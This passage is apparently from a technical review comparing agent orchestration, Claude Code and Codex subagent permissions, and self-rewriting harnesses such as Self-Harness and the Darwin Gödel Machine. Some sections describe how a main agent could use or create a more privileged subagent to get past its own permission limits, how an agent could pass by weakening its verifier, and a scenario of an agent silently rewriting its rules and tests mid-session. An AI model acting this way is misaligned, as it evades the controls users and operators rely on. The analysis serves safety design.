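The second agent did not produce a count either, but the new numbers were right and led to a set of jade figures from the Qing dynasty. The fifth agent ran out of time after finding that the snake's hands were hidden in its sleeves, and the orchestrator passed that finding to the sixth. By the seventh delegation, the orchestrator's tentative answer was 11, and it sent three agents in a row to check whether any other figure's hands were hidden. It then submitted 11. The task cost $3.06, about four times the average for GAIA.

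The orchestrator recovered well from a bad start, and 34 of the 165 GAIA tasks succeeded only after more than five attempts. But it caused the bad start itself by putting a guess into the brief, which it could not check before an inner agent used a whole attempt on it. The three near-identical checks at the end have a similar cause, because the orchestrator could not open the picture and could only keep asking about it. The inner agents could analyse images but also struggled, so a single agent might not have been quicker.

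On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents work at a Linux command line, more progress is lost when a delegation fails. Each inner agent starts in a new container, a sealed-off copy of the computing environment, without anything the previous agent installed or repaired. The orchestrator has to list the steps that worked so that the next agent can repeat them.

### Scores on three benchmarks

Ruan and colleagues compared AOrchestra with a plain ReAct agent, OpenHands, mini-SWE-agent and Anthropic's Claude Code. They tested the systems on all 165 GAIA validation questions, 70 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 100 bugs from SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the percentage solved in a single run, with the best competing system's score in brackets.

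| Model for inner agents | GAIA | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 80.0 (OpenHands, 66.1) | 52.9 (mini-SWE-agent, 34.3) | 82 (ReAct, 64) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.9 (OpenHands, 63.6) | 31.4 (mini-SWE-agent, 30.0) | 76 (mini-SWE-agent, 84) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.6 (OpenHands, 54.5) | 35.7 (Claude Code, 34.3) | 70 (OpenHands, 68) |

With Gemini-3-Flash, AOrchestra leads by 14 to 19 points on each test set. Its average score is 22.1 points above that of mini-SWE-agent, which has the highest average among the rivals using that model. The paper's headline figure, a 16.28% relative improvement, does not match these scores.

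With DeepSeek and Haiku, most of AOrchestra's leads are small, and on Terminal-Bench they amount to one task out of 70. The orchestrator was Gemini-3-Flash in every row, so only the Gemini row compares systems running on the same model. In the DeepSeek and Haiku rows, AOrchestra also used a second model, which its rivals did not.

With DeepSeek-V3.2, AOrchestra scored 76% on SWE-bench Verified, below the 84% of mini-SWE-agent, a far simpler program. With Gemini, AOrchestra scored 82% and mini-SWE-agent 56%. On the same hundred bugs, mini-SWE-agent scored 44% with a third model, and Claude Code scored only 22% and 25% with the two models tested. Differences that large suggest that some pairings of harness and model worked badly for reasons unrelated to orchestration. The DeepSeek result is therefore weak evidence that fixing bugs suits a single agent, even though ToolSelf also gained little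 on this benchmark.

A single run of AOrchestra can also include several tries, since the orchestrator may start over with a new agent after a failure. Ruan and colleagues report results for every system with three runs per task, counting a task as solved if any run succeeds. With Gemini-3-Flash, three runs of OpenHands reached 51.4% on Terminal-Bench, close to AOrchestra's 52.9% from one run. Three runs of mini-SWE-agent reached 85% on SWE-bench Verified, above AOrchestra's 82% from one. This comparison favours the rivals, because any successful run counts for them, while the orchestrator has to recognise a good result itself. Still, much of AOrchestra's advantage in programming may come from being able to try again. Its lead is more robust on GAIA, where one run solved 80.0% of tasks and three runs of OpenHands solved 72.7%.

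Separating the orchestrator from the inner agent makes the inner agent easy to replace. On Terminal-Bench, the same orchestrator scored 48.6% when its inner agents followed the ReAct design and 44.3% when they followed mini-SWE-agent's. Without the orchestrator, those agents scored 28.6% and 34.3%, respectively.

### Training the orchestrator and choosing cheaper models

Ruan and colleagues avoided the problem of working out whether the configurator or the worker caused a failure by training only the orchestrator, and only by imitation. They collected about 2,000 records of orchestration by Gemini-3-Flash and trained the small model Qwen3-8B to reproduce the decisions, maximising

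Σ log p(aₜ* | sₜ),

where sₜ is what the orchestrator knows at step t and aₜ* is the larger model's decision there, either to delegate with particular settings or to finish. The inner agents ran on an untouched Gemini-3-Flash.

They also tried to lower the orchestrator's costs by revising its prompt, without changing its weights. Over five rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the records, scores and costs of six runs and rewrote the part of the prompt that covers which model to pick and when to delegate. A new version replaced the old one if it offered a better balance of accuracy and cost.

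| Orchestrator | Model for inner agents | GAIA (%) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ReAct agent) | Gemini-3-Flash | 49.1 | $0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemini-3-Flash | 57.0 | $0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | Gemini-3-Flash | 68.5 | $0.68 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Gemini-3-Flash | 80.0 | $0.79 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.9 | $0.14 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Its choice from several | 72.1 | $0.70 |
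| Gemini-3-Flash, rewritten prompt | Its choice from several | 75.2 | $0.57 |

Training raised the small orchestrator's score by 11.5 points, so an orchestrator can improve through training without the worker having to learn alongside it. Part of the gain came from the trained model making 56% more attempts than the untrained one, and the cost per task nearly doubled.

With the rewritten prompt, the system solved five more of the 165 questions and its average cost fell by 18.5%. Letting the orchestrator choose among models was still less accurate than giving every inner agent Gemini-3-Flash, which cost $0.79. Using DeepSeek-V3.2 for everything gave 67.9% accuracy at a quarter of the price of the improved mix of models. Choosing a model for each sub-task is sensible, but here it offers just one more compromise between price and accuracy.

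All of these versions cost much more than a single agent. AOrchestra with Gemini-3-Flash in both roles cost about eleven times as much per question as the ReAct agent.

### Details that never reach the orchestrator

The main objection to a separate orchestrator, raised by Zhou and colleagues, is that it works from incomplete reports. They point to OWL, where a planner divides the task, a coordinator assigns the parts to specialised workers, and the planner tries again after failures. With the 14B model, OWL scored 29.2% on GAIA, below the fixed agent's 32.1% and well below ToolSelf's 43.0%. But OWL's workers have preset roles, so its score doesn't measure how well an orchestrator could do if it designed each worker for the job.

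A more direct test used a decoupled version of ToolSelf. The working agent still decides when to reconfigure and writes the stage summary and the request, but a second copy of the same model writes the new configuration. This second copy receives the main task, the request, the full tool pool and all the stage summaries, but not the web pages, error messages and reasoning in the working agent's context.

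| Average of five task sets (%) | Fixed agent | Separate configurator | Ordinary ToolSelf | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B model | 25.9 | 33.5 | 37.8 | 64% |
| 8B model | 15.2 | 24.9 | 31.0 | 61% |

Ordinary ToolSelf scored higher on all five sets at both model sizes. The gap was widest on the web-only GAIA questions with the 8B model, at 11.7 points, and narrowest on bug-fixing, at 1.7 points for both models. Higher scores in all ten comparisons are hard to explain by luck, but its 14B average of 37.8% came from a fairly lucky run, so the true gap at that size is probably somewhat smaller than the measured 4.3 points.

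With a separate configurator, the agent kept about three fifths of ToolSelf's improvement over the fixed agent. This supports a weaker claim than the one Zhou and colleagues make, that keeping configuration and execution together is a key driver of ToolSelf's gains.

The test also provides less evidence about separation than its name implies. Both versions use the same model with the same weights and differ only in the text the model reads before it writes the configuration. If the second copy had received the full record of the stage, it would have had the same material as the working agent and should have made much the same choices. The test therefore measures the loss from withholding that record. A developer could reduce the loss by giving the orchestrator more to read, but this would make its context longer and more cluttered.

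One of the main practical reasons for separating the two roles is that the orchestrator can be a stronger model than the workers, and using the same model for both also gives up that advantage. AOrchestra's DeepSeek and Haiku results come from such a setup, with Gemini-3-Flash directing another model.

More information does not always help the inner agent, either. Ruan and colleagues compared three ways of filling in the context setting on 50 GAIA questions. Inner agents got 42 questions right when they received only an instruction, 42 when they inherited everything the orchestrator had, and 46 when they received a selection from it. (These counts come from the scores for each difficulty level, which are inconsistent with the averages printed beside them.) A difference of four questions is too small to establish that selection helps. The experiment also does not resolve Zhou and colleagues'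 objection, because "everything the orchestrator had" was itself a set of summaries.

Evidence from computer-checked proofs suggests that the benefit of a separate orchestrator depends on how hard the problem is. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) asked models to write programs and to prove in Lean, a proof-checking language, that the programs meet their specifications. One of the orchestrators could resume from a subagent's full context instead of relying on a summary. It solved a wider range of moderately difficult problems than a single agent did, with fewer tokens. The single agent kept an advantage on the hardest problems, which Yao attributes to uninterrupted work.

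Some projects are too large for one agent to hold in its context. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026) had an orchestrator assign proof tasks to specialised agents to formalise a central theorem of quantum physics. The core of the formalisation runs to about 62,000 lines of Lean. They argue that no single session could reliably keep track of the source papers, the existing library, the state of the proof and the intended theorem. The agents therefore shared a written blueprint of the whole argument and a memory that persisted between sessions, instead of relying on reports alone.

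Their worst errors came from wrong goals rather than lost details. Early on, the agents added an assumption that made the theorem easier to prove but restricted it to a much smaller class of cases, and many later proofs depended on that assumption. Lean accepted the work because the narrower theorem was true. The human supervisors noticed the problem when they reviewed the blueprint, and the orchestrator sent agents to rebuild the argument. An orchestrator does not protect a project from a wrong goal if it misunderstands the goal in the same way as its agents.

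### Subagents and workflows in current products

Many coding agents now offer a version of this arrangement. Willison (2026) wrote in March that the subagent pattern had wide support, and listed documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic and several other developers. In most of these products the main agent can also do the work itself, so the separation is looser than in AOrchestra.

In Claude Code, the main agent starts a subagent by naming a type and writing a task for it. The subagent works in its own context and returns a summary. Anthropic provides some types, such as a read-only agent for exploring code, and users can define others in short files. A definition file contains standing instructions and can set the subagent's tools, model, permission mode and connections to outside services.

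| Setting | Orchestrator in AOrchestra | Main agent in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Writes it for each delegation | Writes the task; the file supplies standing instructions |
| Context | Selects it from earlier results | Includes it in the task |
| Tools | Can choose a subset on GAIA | Picks a type; the file sets the tools, or the subagent inherits most of the main agent's |
| Model | Chooses from a list | Can choose for each call |
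| Permissions | Cannot choose | Cannot choose for each call; the file and the main agent's own mode determine them |

The main agent can also pass on an effort level, which affects how much work the model puts in, if the user asks for one. It can set the other settings indirectly. A user can ask Claude to write a new definition file, which Claude Code picks up within seconds. The main agent can then delegate to a kind of subagent that did not exist when the session began.

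OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is more restrained about delegating and starts a subagent only when the user explicitly asks, according to OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI's *Subagents* explains that a custom agent file must contain a name, a description and instructions, and may set a model, a reasoning effort, a sandbox mode and outside tool servers. The subagent takes from the parent session any settings the file omits. By default, Codex subagents cannot start their own subagents, according to Vaughan's *The Official Codex Subagents Documentation* (2026).

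Since May 2026, Claude Code has also been able to write the orchestrator as a program. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes this as Claude writing its own harness for the task. In what Anthropic calls a dynamic workflow, Claude writes a JavaScript script that starts many subagents, passes results between them, and repeats or skips steps depending on what they return. Claude Code runs the script in the background, and only the final answer enters Claude's context, so a job with hundreds of files does not fill it with intermediate reports.

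A workflow makes the plan more dependable but less flexible. The script will not skip file 312, but it can respond only to situations that Claude wrote it to handle. AOrchestra's orchestrator reads each result and can revise its plan, as it did with the catalogue numbers. Hermes Agent, another product, has copied the workflow approach. Teknium, in *Dynamic Workflow*, attributes the approach's value to moving the plan and the intermediate results out of the model's context rather than to the number of subagents.

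Users can usually approve or reject a workflow before it starts. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* says Claude Code asks for confirmation the first time a workflow is about to run, and administrators can turn the feature off. At the command line, users can see the planned phases and read the script before approving it. The confirmation request depends on the permission mode. In runs with no person present, Claude Code never shows it and relies on permission rules or other automatic checks instead. A setting called ultracode lets Claude decide which tasks to use a workflow for.

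### When a subagent has more authority than its parent

A subagent usually works within its parent's limits. In Claude Code, it inherits the main agent's permission mode unless its definition file names another. If the main agent is in one of the three most permissive modes, the subagent inherits that mode regardless of the file. Subagents in a workflow follow the same rules. When a classifier reviews their actions instead of a person, it does not treat instructions from the workflow script as requests from the user, so Claude cannot authorise an action just by writing it into a subagent's task.

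But a Claude Code subagent can have tools and permissions that its parent lacks. The file that defines it can connect it to outside tool servers that the main agent can't use, which Anthropic recommends to keep long tool descriptions out of the main context. The file can also set a looser permission mode, so that the subagent edits files without asking even if the main agent has to ask. Since version 2.1.267, the file can no longer turn off all permission prompts for a subagent whose parent still has to ask.

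In these cases the extra authority comes from whoever wrote the definition file, not from the main agent. But the main agent chooses when to call the subagent and writes its task, so it can use the subagent to do things it could not do directly. In the billing case, a main agent without database access could ask a subagent that has it to delete the duplicate charges. If the main agent may also write definition files without asking permission, it could create that subagent itself. However, Claude Code loads a new tool server from a project's own files only if the user has marked the folder as trusted, and an organisation's restrictions on servers apply to every subagent.

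Codex files can override a session's settings too, including the sandbox mode. But according to a third-party Codex toolkit's documentation on HexDocs, Codex loads a custom agent's settings and then reapplies any sandbox or approval changes the user has made in the parent session, so tightening the rules midway also tightens them for new subagents.

Restricting a subagent's tools can achieve less than it appears to. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* gives the example of a research subagent that has a command line and tools for reading and searching files, but none for editing them. In July 2026, the document stated that this subagent could not edit or write files. By November, Anthropic had corrected the description to note that the subagent can still change files through the command line.

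Permissions can also spread from a subagent to its parent. When a background subagent needs approval, Claude Code shows the request in the main session and names the subagent. If the user grants permission for the rest of the session, that permission also covers the main agent.

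## The case for letting agents rewrite their own software and keep the changes

ToolSelf and AOrchestra choose settings for a harness that people wrote, and nearly everything they choose is discarded when the task ends. A more ambitious view is that the harness is a program with bugs the agent could fix. A coding agent that can repair other people's code should be able to repair the code that runs it, and repairs that work should stay in place for later tasks.

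Suppose the billing agent's harness shows the model only the first hundred lines of any query result, and the duplicate charges appear further down. A new set of tools or a new subagent would hit the same limit every night. The lasting fix is to change the few lines of code that truncate the output.

Engineers can make such changes themselves, and usually do. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that hand-tuning can't keep up with new models, each of which has its own habits and typical errors. Shah and Kathrotia say hand-tuning is also unreliable, citing audits of dozens of harness releases in which human changes often brought no improvement or broke tasks that had worked before.

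### Four components and a constrained search

Shah and Kathrotia divide the harness into four components that an optimiser may edit.

| Component | What it does | A typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Context and state | Assembles the instructions and history, and shortens old output | A summary drops a constraint that the user set |
| Agent control | Sets turn limits, breaks loops, delegates work | The run ends before the tests do |
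| Action interface | Turns the model's output into commands and edits, and formats the results | The editing tool rejects a correct patch over its format |
| Verification and recovery | Intercepts an attempt to stop and runs checks | An empty patch goes through as finished work |

In the outer loop, the optimiser diagnoses failures on a set of development tasks, proposes a patch to these components, validates it and deploys it. It can merge the patch into the default harness, add the new version to an archive of variants, or give the new version to a router that picks a harness for each task.

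Shah and Kathrotia state the goal as an optimisation problem:

max over h of E[R_x(τ)], subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ B_tok and G_val(h, h₀) = 1.

Here h is the harness, made up of the four components, while the model's weights stay frozen. Running the agent on a task x produces a record τ of what it did. The verifier R_x scores that record 1 for success and 0 for failure, so E[R_x(τ)] is the average success rate over the tasks the agent will meet. C(τ) is the number of tokens the run used, and B_tok is the limit on the average of C(τ) across runs. The gate G_val compares the candidate with the starting harness h₀, and equals 1 only if the new code runs and the candidate does no worse than h₀ on a separate set of validation tasks.

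Each condition blocks an easy way to raise the score. Without the token limit, an optimiser could raise accuracy by letting the agent run longer. Without the gate, it could fill the harness with tricks that work only on the development tasks. The verifier must be in read-only storage because an agent that could edit it might pass by weakening the tests.

Nobody can measure the average over all future tasks, so real systems estimate it from a few dozen or a few hundred. Shah and Kathrotia's method approximates the solution by changing one component at a time, then merging the results.

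### Telling a harness fault from a limit of the model

A patch to the harness can only help if the harness caused the failure. Shah and Kathrotia test for this by comparing the model's reasoning with the outcome. They attribute a failure to the harness if the run failed because a tool rejected the edit or the loop stopped early, and the model had either identified the right fix in its reasoning or solved the task on another try. They attribute it to the model if the tools worked, the model received all the results and every attempt still produced a wrong solution. In that case, the optimiser should propose no patch.

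Self-Harness automatically gives each failed run a signature that records what the verifier rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed to the rejection, and the general habit behind that behaviour. It treats two failures as the same problem only if all three match.

In one terminal task from the *Self-Harness* experiments, an agent running on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had to produce a script, extract.js. It wrote the script but hit errors when it tried to overwrite and edit it. After repeated attempts to change the file, the agent deleted it and stopped, and the verifier reported a missing file. An agent that never started the script would fail the same check, so the report alone doesn't show what needs repair. But this agent had shown that it could write the script, and the run failed because of file errors, so by Shah and Kathrotia's test the harness was at fault.

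When shown clusters of its own failures, the same model proposed a patch to the harness. After a tool error, the harness now inserts a message telling the agent to find the missing file and create it immediately. With the patch, the agent rebuilt the script, corrected its parsing, wrote the output and checked it. The patch is crude because it appears to blame a missing file or directory for any tool error, which will sometimes be false.

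The test also doesn't cleanly separate the two kinds of failure. A more careful model would not have deleted a file it had to deliver, so calling this a harness fault means little more than that changing the harness was enough to prevent it. A model near the limit of its ability will sometimes succeed on a retry by luck, and under the test, that success would count as evidence against the harness.

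Diagnosis seems to need less ability than one might expect. In experiments that Shah and Kathrotia cite, models above roughly 32 billion parameters proposed patches about as useful as those from frontier models. Agents of middling ability gained most from the patches, because very weak ones failed to follow the new rules. *HarnessX* (2026) reports a related pattern on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, where an evolved harness added 44.0 points for the small Qwen3.5-9B and 11.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

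### What the systems add to their harnesses

Shah and Kathrotia find that optimisers invent the same few mechanisms across about twenty systems. The most valuable are checks that run before the agent stops. The harness blocks the agent from finishing until the required files exist and the tests have run, and it may start a small subagent to review the patch. Stopping too early is among the most common failures in coding and terminal work, so preventing it gives one of the largest gains.

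A reasoning model can use up its whole thinking allowance without calling a tool, which leaves the loop with nothing to execute. The harness also detects these empty turns, summarises the reasoning so far and prompts the model to continue.

Loop breakers count repeated errors or identical commands and prompt the agent to change its approach. In *Self-Harness*, MiniMax M2.5 changed its harness to instruct the agent, after 50 tool messages, to summarise its evidence and take the smallest remaining step. Qwen3.5 added a tighter limit of three consecutive exploratory steps without a file change.

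Many harnesses run each command in a new shell, so a change of folder or a newly installed program can be lost before the next command. Persistent shell state solves this problem, which is specific to agents. Shah and Kathrotia describe code that saves these changes and restores them. GLM-5, the third model in *Self-Harness*, added an instruction to make the changes persist and to check that the new program was still reachable.

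A competent engineer would have thought of most of these. More interestingly, the three models started from the same bare harness and ended up with different additions, with each model's additions suited to its own recurring mistakes.

### From the Darwin Gödel Machine to Self-Harness

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) and *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) set the pattern by each giving a coding agent its own source code to edit and benchmarks to test the result. In 2026, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) let the agent rewrite more of itself, while Self-Harness let it rewrite much less.

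| System | What it may edit | How it chooses a version to build on | Can it edit its own improvement procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own codebase | Draws from an archive at random, favouring high scores and few offspring | In part: it writes the edits, but a fixed step turns test logs into instructions |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Its whole codebase, including its subagents and the overseer that watches for loops | Takes the best version so far | In part: the editor is the program under repair, but researchers set the scoring formula |
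| Hyperagents | One program that both solves tasks and improves itself | Draws from an archive in the same way | Yes, except the rules for choosing and testing versions |
| Self-Harness | Declared settings in one harness file | Keeps edits that pass a fixed rule | No |

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Real agents can't produce such proofs in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested each new version on a benchmark instead. The system archives every version that can still edit code, including poor ones, because their descendants can be good. Two ancestors of the best agent in the main run scored below their own parents.

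Over 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the system's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. A run took about two weeks. The agent gave itself an editing tool that replaces a specific piece of text instead of the whole file, and a routine that attempts a task several times and has another model pick the best attempt. When the original agent made all the edits, progress soon slowed, which suggests that better coding agents were also better at improving themselves.

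Robeyns and colleagues counted money and time as well as accuracy. Their agents' utility was

U = 0.5 · score + 0.25 · (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 · (1 − min(1, time/300 s)),

and an agent that ran out of time got half of that. By this formula, solving every problem at the maximum cost and time is worth no more than doing nothing instantly for free. The actual agents averaged about $2 and two minutes per problem, well away from that extreme.

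Their agent's score on 50 SWE-bench Verified problems rose from 17% to 53% in a 15-round run that cost about $7,000. Progress was uneven, and the score fell to 27% one round before the peak. The edits achieved little on mathematics and science questions. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 87% and 79% on the two question sets by itself, while the agent built partly around it started at an average of 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that added reasoning steps may interrupt a model that already reasons well. Both agents' SWE-bench scores are now well below those of the best models.

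The Darwin Gödel Machine is tested on coding and improves itself by coding, so it depends on gains in one carrying over to the other. But an agent that gets better at reviewing papers doesn't become better at editing its own code. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues therefore put the part that solves tasks and the part that makes improvements into one program, and let the agent edit both.

Their system reached 71% accuracy at predicting which machine-learning papers a conference would accept, compared with 0% when the improving part stayed fixed. The 0% exaggerates the difference because it came from answers in the wrong format, which one early improvement fixed. In a more informative transfer test, they took improvers that had developed on paper review and robotics, froze them, and gave them 50 rounds on a new task, grading olympiad mathematics. These typically produced a grader with 63% accuracy,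 while the original improver produced nothing usable. Transferring only the improver gave nearly the same gain, while transferring only the task-solver added 10 points.

Much of what the improver had learned was record-keeping. It had written a tracker of scores by generation and a memory for notes. One note recorded that a change to the paper reviewer had overcorrected and made it accept 94% of papers. These habits seem to save time more than they raise the best accuracy the system can reach. After 200 rounds, a system starting from scratch graded with 61% accuracy and one with the transferred improver graded with 64%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues don't claim to have shown improvement that speeds itself up.

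Self-Harness gives up most of this freedom. The model proposes several small edits at a time, and an edit survives only if

Δ_in ≥ 0, Δ_ho ≥ 0 and max(Δ_in, Δ_ho) > 0,

where Δ_in is the change in tasks passed among those whose failures the model studied, and Δ_ho is the change among tasks it never saw. An edit that helps one group at the other's expense fails, even if the total rises. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tried three models on three benchmarks, and overall scores rose in all nine cases, by between 3.5 and 40.6 points. The unseen tasks also decided which edits survived, so some improvement on them was built in. *Raven* (2026) describes a similarly bounded design, in which a separate program edits the harness within set limits.

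### Why systems edit one component at a time

The parts of a harness depend on one another in ways that are easy to miss. A new filter that shortens test output may remove the error trace that a new stopping check relies on, so two edits that are reasonable on their own can break the agent together. Changing everything at once also makes it hard to learn from the result, because one good edit may raise the score despite four bad ones.

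*ModularRSI* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of improving a terminal agent's harness, using the same practice tasks and number of passes for each. The first divided the harness into five modules, improved each separately from the same starting point, and then merged them in a final pass that checked for conflicts. This raised the share of successful runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 47.6% to 52.4%. Editing the five modules jointly lowered it to 44.2%, and editing the harness without dividing it lowered it to 46.4%.

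The two lower scores fall short of the starting harness by only nine and three runs out of 267, so they are better evidence that unrestricted editing didn't help than that it did harm. But it did make the agent less consistent. With undivided editing, the share of tasks solved at least once in three runs rose from 58.4% to 64.0%, while the share solved all three times fell from 30.3% to 24.7%.

Shah and Kathrotia ran a smaller comparison on bugs from SWE-bench Lite. They began with a bare 142-line harness that allowed 12 turns, with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the agent and Gemini 4 Carbon as the main optimiser. They used 12 bugs from the SymPy mathematics library to guide the edits and eight more for validation. The final test had 20 other SymPy bugs and 20 from Django, a web framework. They then moved the finished harnesses, unchanged, to a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon.

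| Harness | Bugs fixed, of 40 | Tokens per task | Bugs fixed with Argon, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 2 | 114,800 | 4 |
| Starting harness, best of three tries | 2 | 237,600 | not reported |
| Written rules added | 1 | 60,500 | 6 |
| All four components rewritten at once | 17 | 451,600 | 12 |
| One component at a time, with a gate | 16 | 46,700 | 15 |

On the original model, the complete rewrite fixed one more bug than the gated version but was much less efficient. It raised the turn limit from 12 to 28 and let old output accumulate, using nearly ten times as many tokens as the gated version. It then fell behind on Argon.

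The gated version accepted three changes: shortening old output, showing smaller sections of files with a guard against empty patches, and checking at the end that the code compiled and a test had passed. It rejected a higher turn limit, which had helped on the development bugs but lowered validation accuracy and exceeded the budget of 110,000 tokens.

This comparison can't isolate the benefit of editing one component at a time, because the gated method used 100 trial runs to find its harness, while the rewrite used only 24 and had neither a validation set nor a token limit. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, removing the gates lowered the score more than removing any other feature they tested. It fell from 52.4% to 48.3%, close to the starting score.

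The written rules did badly for a different reason, which is that the agent did not always follow them. The first rule told it not to finish with an empty or untested patch, but on the Django bugs these unverified finishes rose from three to six out of 20. When code blocked them instead, there were none. Written rules can still work, but only as long as the model follows them, and many of the successful edits in *Self-Harness* were sentences in the prompt.

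### Rules, tools and edits that accumulate

Lasting changes also apply to tasks they don't suit, and the problems build up, most clearly in instruction files. An optimiser that reads one failed run can't distinguish a slip, such as a mistyped search, from a missing rule, so it writes a rule. Shah and Kathrotia cite cases of rules against violations that never occurred. An agent that adds rules without deleting any ends up with a long file that contradicts itself and takes up context on every task. The usual remedies are to write a rule only after a failure recurs and to delete rules that don't help. In research that Shah and Kathrotia cite, short prohibitions also worked better than step-by-step advice, which made agents rigid when a task departed from the expected pattern.

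Tools accumulate in the same way. When two tools have overlapping descriptions, the model may choose the wrong one or fill in the wrong arguments, and an agent with a large collection can perform worse than one with only a command line. Wu and colleagues had a model merge similar functions during practice and select only the relevant ones for each task. Without either step, the score fell to 49.8%. Live-SWE-agent largely avoids the problem because it writes new tools for each bug, though it sometimes writes the same tool again.

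Conflicting edits are harder to prevent. *HarnessX* attributes them to harnesses that mix prompts, tool code, retry rules and memory in the same places, so that a change to one silently breaks another. It builds the harness from small units that attach at eight fixed points in the loop, and strictly limits what a unit may alter at each point. The units fit together as code, but two can still work against each other in practice. According to Shah and Kathrotia, the signs are patches that pass alone but fail together, or a sudden jump in the number of turns.

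### Patching the harness for the task at hand

All four systems in the line from the Darwin Gödel Machine to Self-Harness change between attempts. They run one version on a batch of tasks, study the results, and only then edit it. An agent stuck halfway through a billing job would get no help from them until the next version.

A smaller group of systems adapts to the current task. Xia and colleagues' Live-SWE-agent writes tools while it works, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, calls it the first software agent to evolve in real time. Gödel Agent, an earlier system tested on mathematics and language questions, replaces small parts of its own program while running. In Claude Code's dynamic workflows, Claude writes a script for the current job. JIT-Agent generates a complete harness for each task before attempting it, while Harness-R1 patches the harness after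 a failure and runs the same task again.

In *Turbo Harness*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine a general harness, kept across tasks, with a patch for each task. They first use an optimiser to find the general harness, then condense the record of that search into a playbook of edits that helped and edits that didn't. Before each run, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads the task, the harness and the playbook, and writes one patch. They trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding patches that led the agent to succeed.

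On 50 bugs from 25 Python projects, the patches raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 50.7% to 64.0% and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 70.7% to 88.0%. Gemini's average number of steps also fell from 23.1 to 8.7. The reported costs exclude the search, the training and the patching model. The gains required both the playbook and the training. With Haiku, the small model scored 50.0% with only the playbook and 49.3% with only the training.

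If the patch applies cleanly, it takes effect immediately. Otherwise, the agent falls back on the general harness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues test the patching model during training, but they don't test each patch before the agent uses it. Self-Harness can try an edit on dozens of tasks before adopting it, whereas a patch written for one task has no other tasks on which it can be tested first.

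## The case for fixed configurations and for changes that need outside approval

Any test or approval applies only to the agent as it was at the time. If a company tests its billing agent on Monday and the agent has rewritten its own instructions by Thursday, Monday's results are for a different agent. The strictest solution is to keep the configuration fixed throughout the run. A more permissive one is to let the agent propose changes but require each one to pass a check it doesn't control.

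### Why fix the configuration in advance

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, describe how an approval can become outdated within a single session. A user authorizes a coding agent to find out why a test is failing. The agent saves some untrusted tool output as a rule for later use, replaces a local test with one that uses the network, and passes the next phase to a subagent that releases software. The session's credentials still work, so the changed agent has all the access the user gave the original. Zhang and Zhang would manage such changes rather than ban them, but a ban would prevent all three.

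Fixed settings also make failures easier to trace. If a fixed agent succeeds one day and fails the next, the cause must be the model, the input or the environment. If an agent reconfigures itself, an engineer first has to work out which configuration it was using when it failed. Fixed designs can also perform well. Both mini-SWE-agent and AgentSPEX beat a more adaptable system in at least one comparison.

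Finally, a written configuration is easy to protect. The company can keep it in read-only storage and compare it with the approved copy before every run. This catches every change, but Zhang and Zhang point out that it also rejects many harmless ones. For example, an agent would fail the check if it had saved one useful date to its memory.

Some developers already deliberately limit how much their agents can adapt, according to *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers handle the risks of agent products. One participant's agent now runs as a "predefined workflow" instead of a fully adaptable system. Others defined the purpose and scope of each tool more narrowly, so the agent had fewer ambiguous options.

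Security guidance supports the weaker position of fixing only the outer limits of what an agent can do. *Secure agent tool usage*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, recommends checking every tool call against a written policy and limiting agents to approved tools. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) notes that OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance, lists tool misuse and "excessive agency" as risks. An agent that follows the kind of policy AWS recommends could still change its sub-goal, its notes or its choice among approved tools.

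An approval can stop being valid even when the configuration is fixed. Zhang and Zhang give the example of an agent that moves from testing code to pushing it to a shared repository. Its model, software and tools have not changed, but its next mistake will affect other people. The billing agent makes a similar move when it goes from explaining the fault to repairing it.

Fixed defences can also fail against risks that their designers did not foresee. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, tested ShieldAgent, an existing system that detects unsafe agent behaviour. It had an F1 score of 0.83 on one benchmark but 0.18 on another. F1 combines the share of unsafe cases a system catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Their own system, EVOLVE, writes new safety checks as it encounters new risks, and scored between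 0.86 and 0.92 across the benchmarks.

But the new checks were often faulty. When EVOLVE ran on DeepSeek or GPT-4o, a language model acting as judge judged that over 20% of the checks it first wrote contained security vulnerabilities. A separate auditing agent reduced the share among DeepSeek's programming checks from 44.8% to 8.2%. So although Yang and colleagues argue against fixed defences, they still needed something like an approval gate for new checks.

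### How the Self-Healing Harness tests a proposed rule

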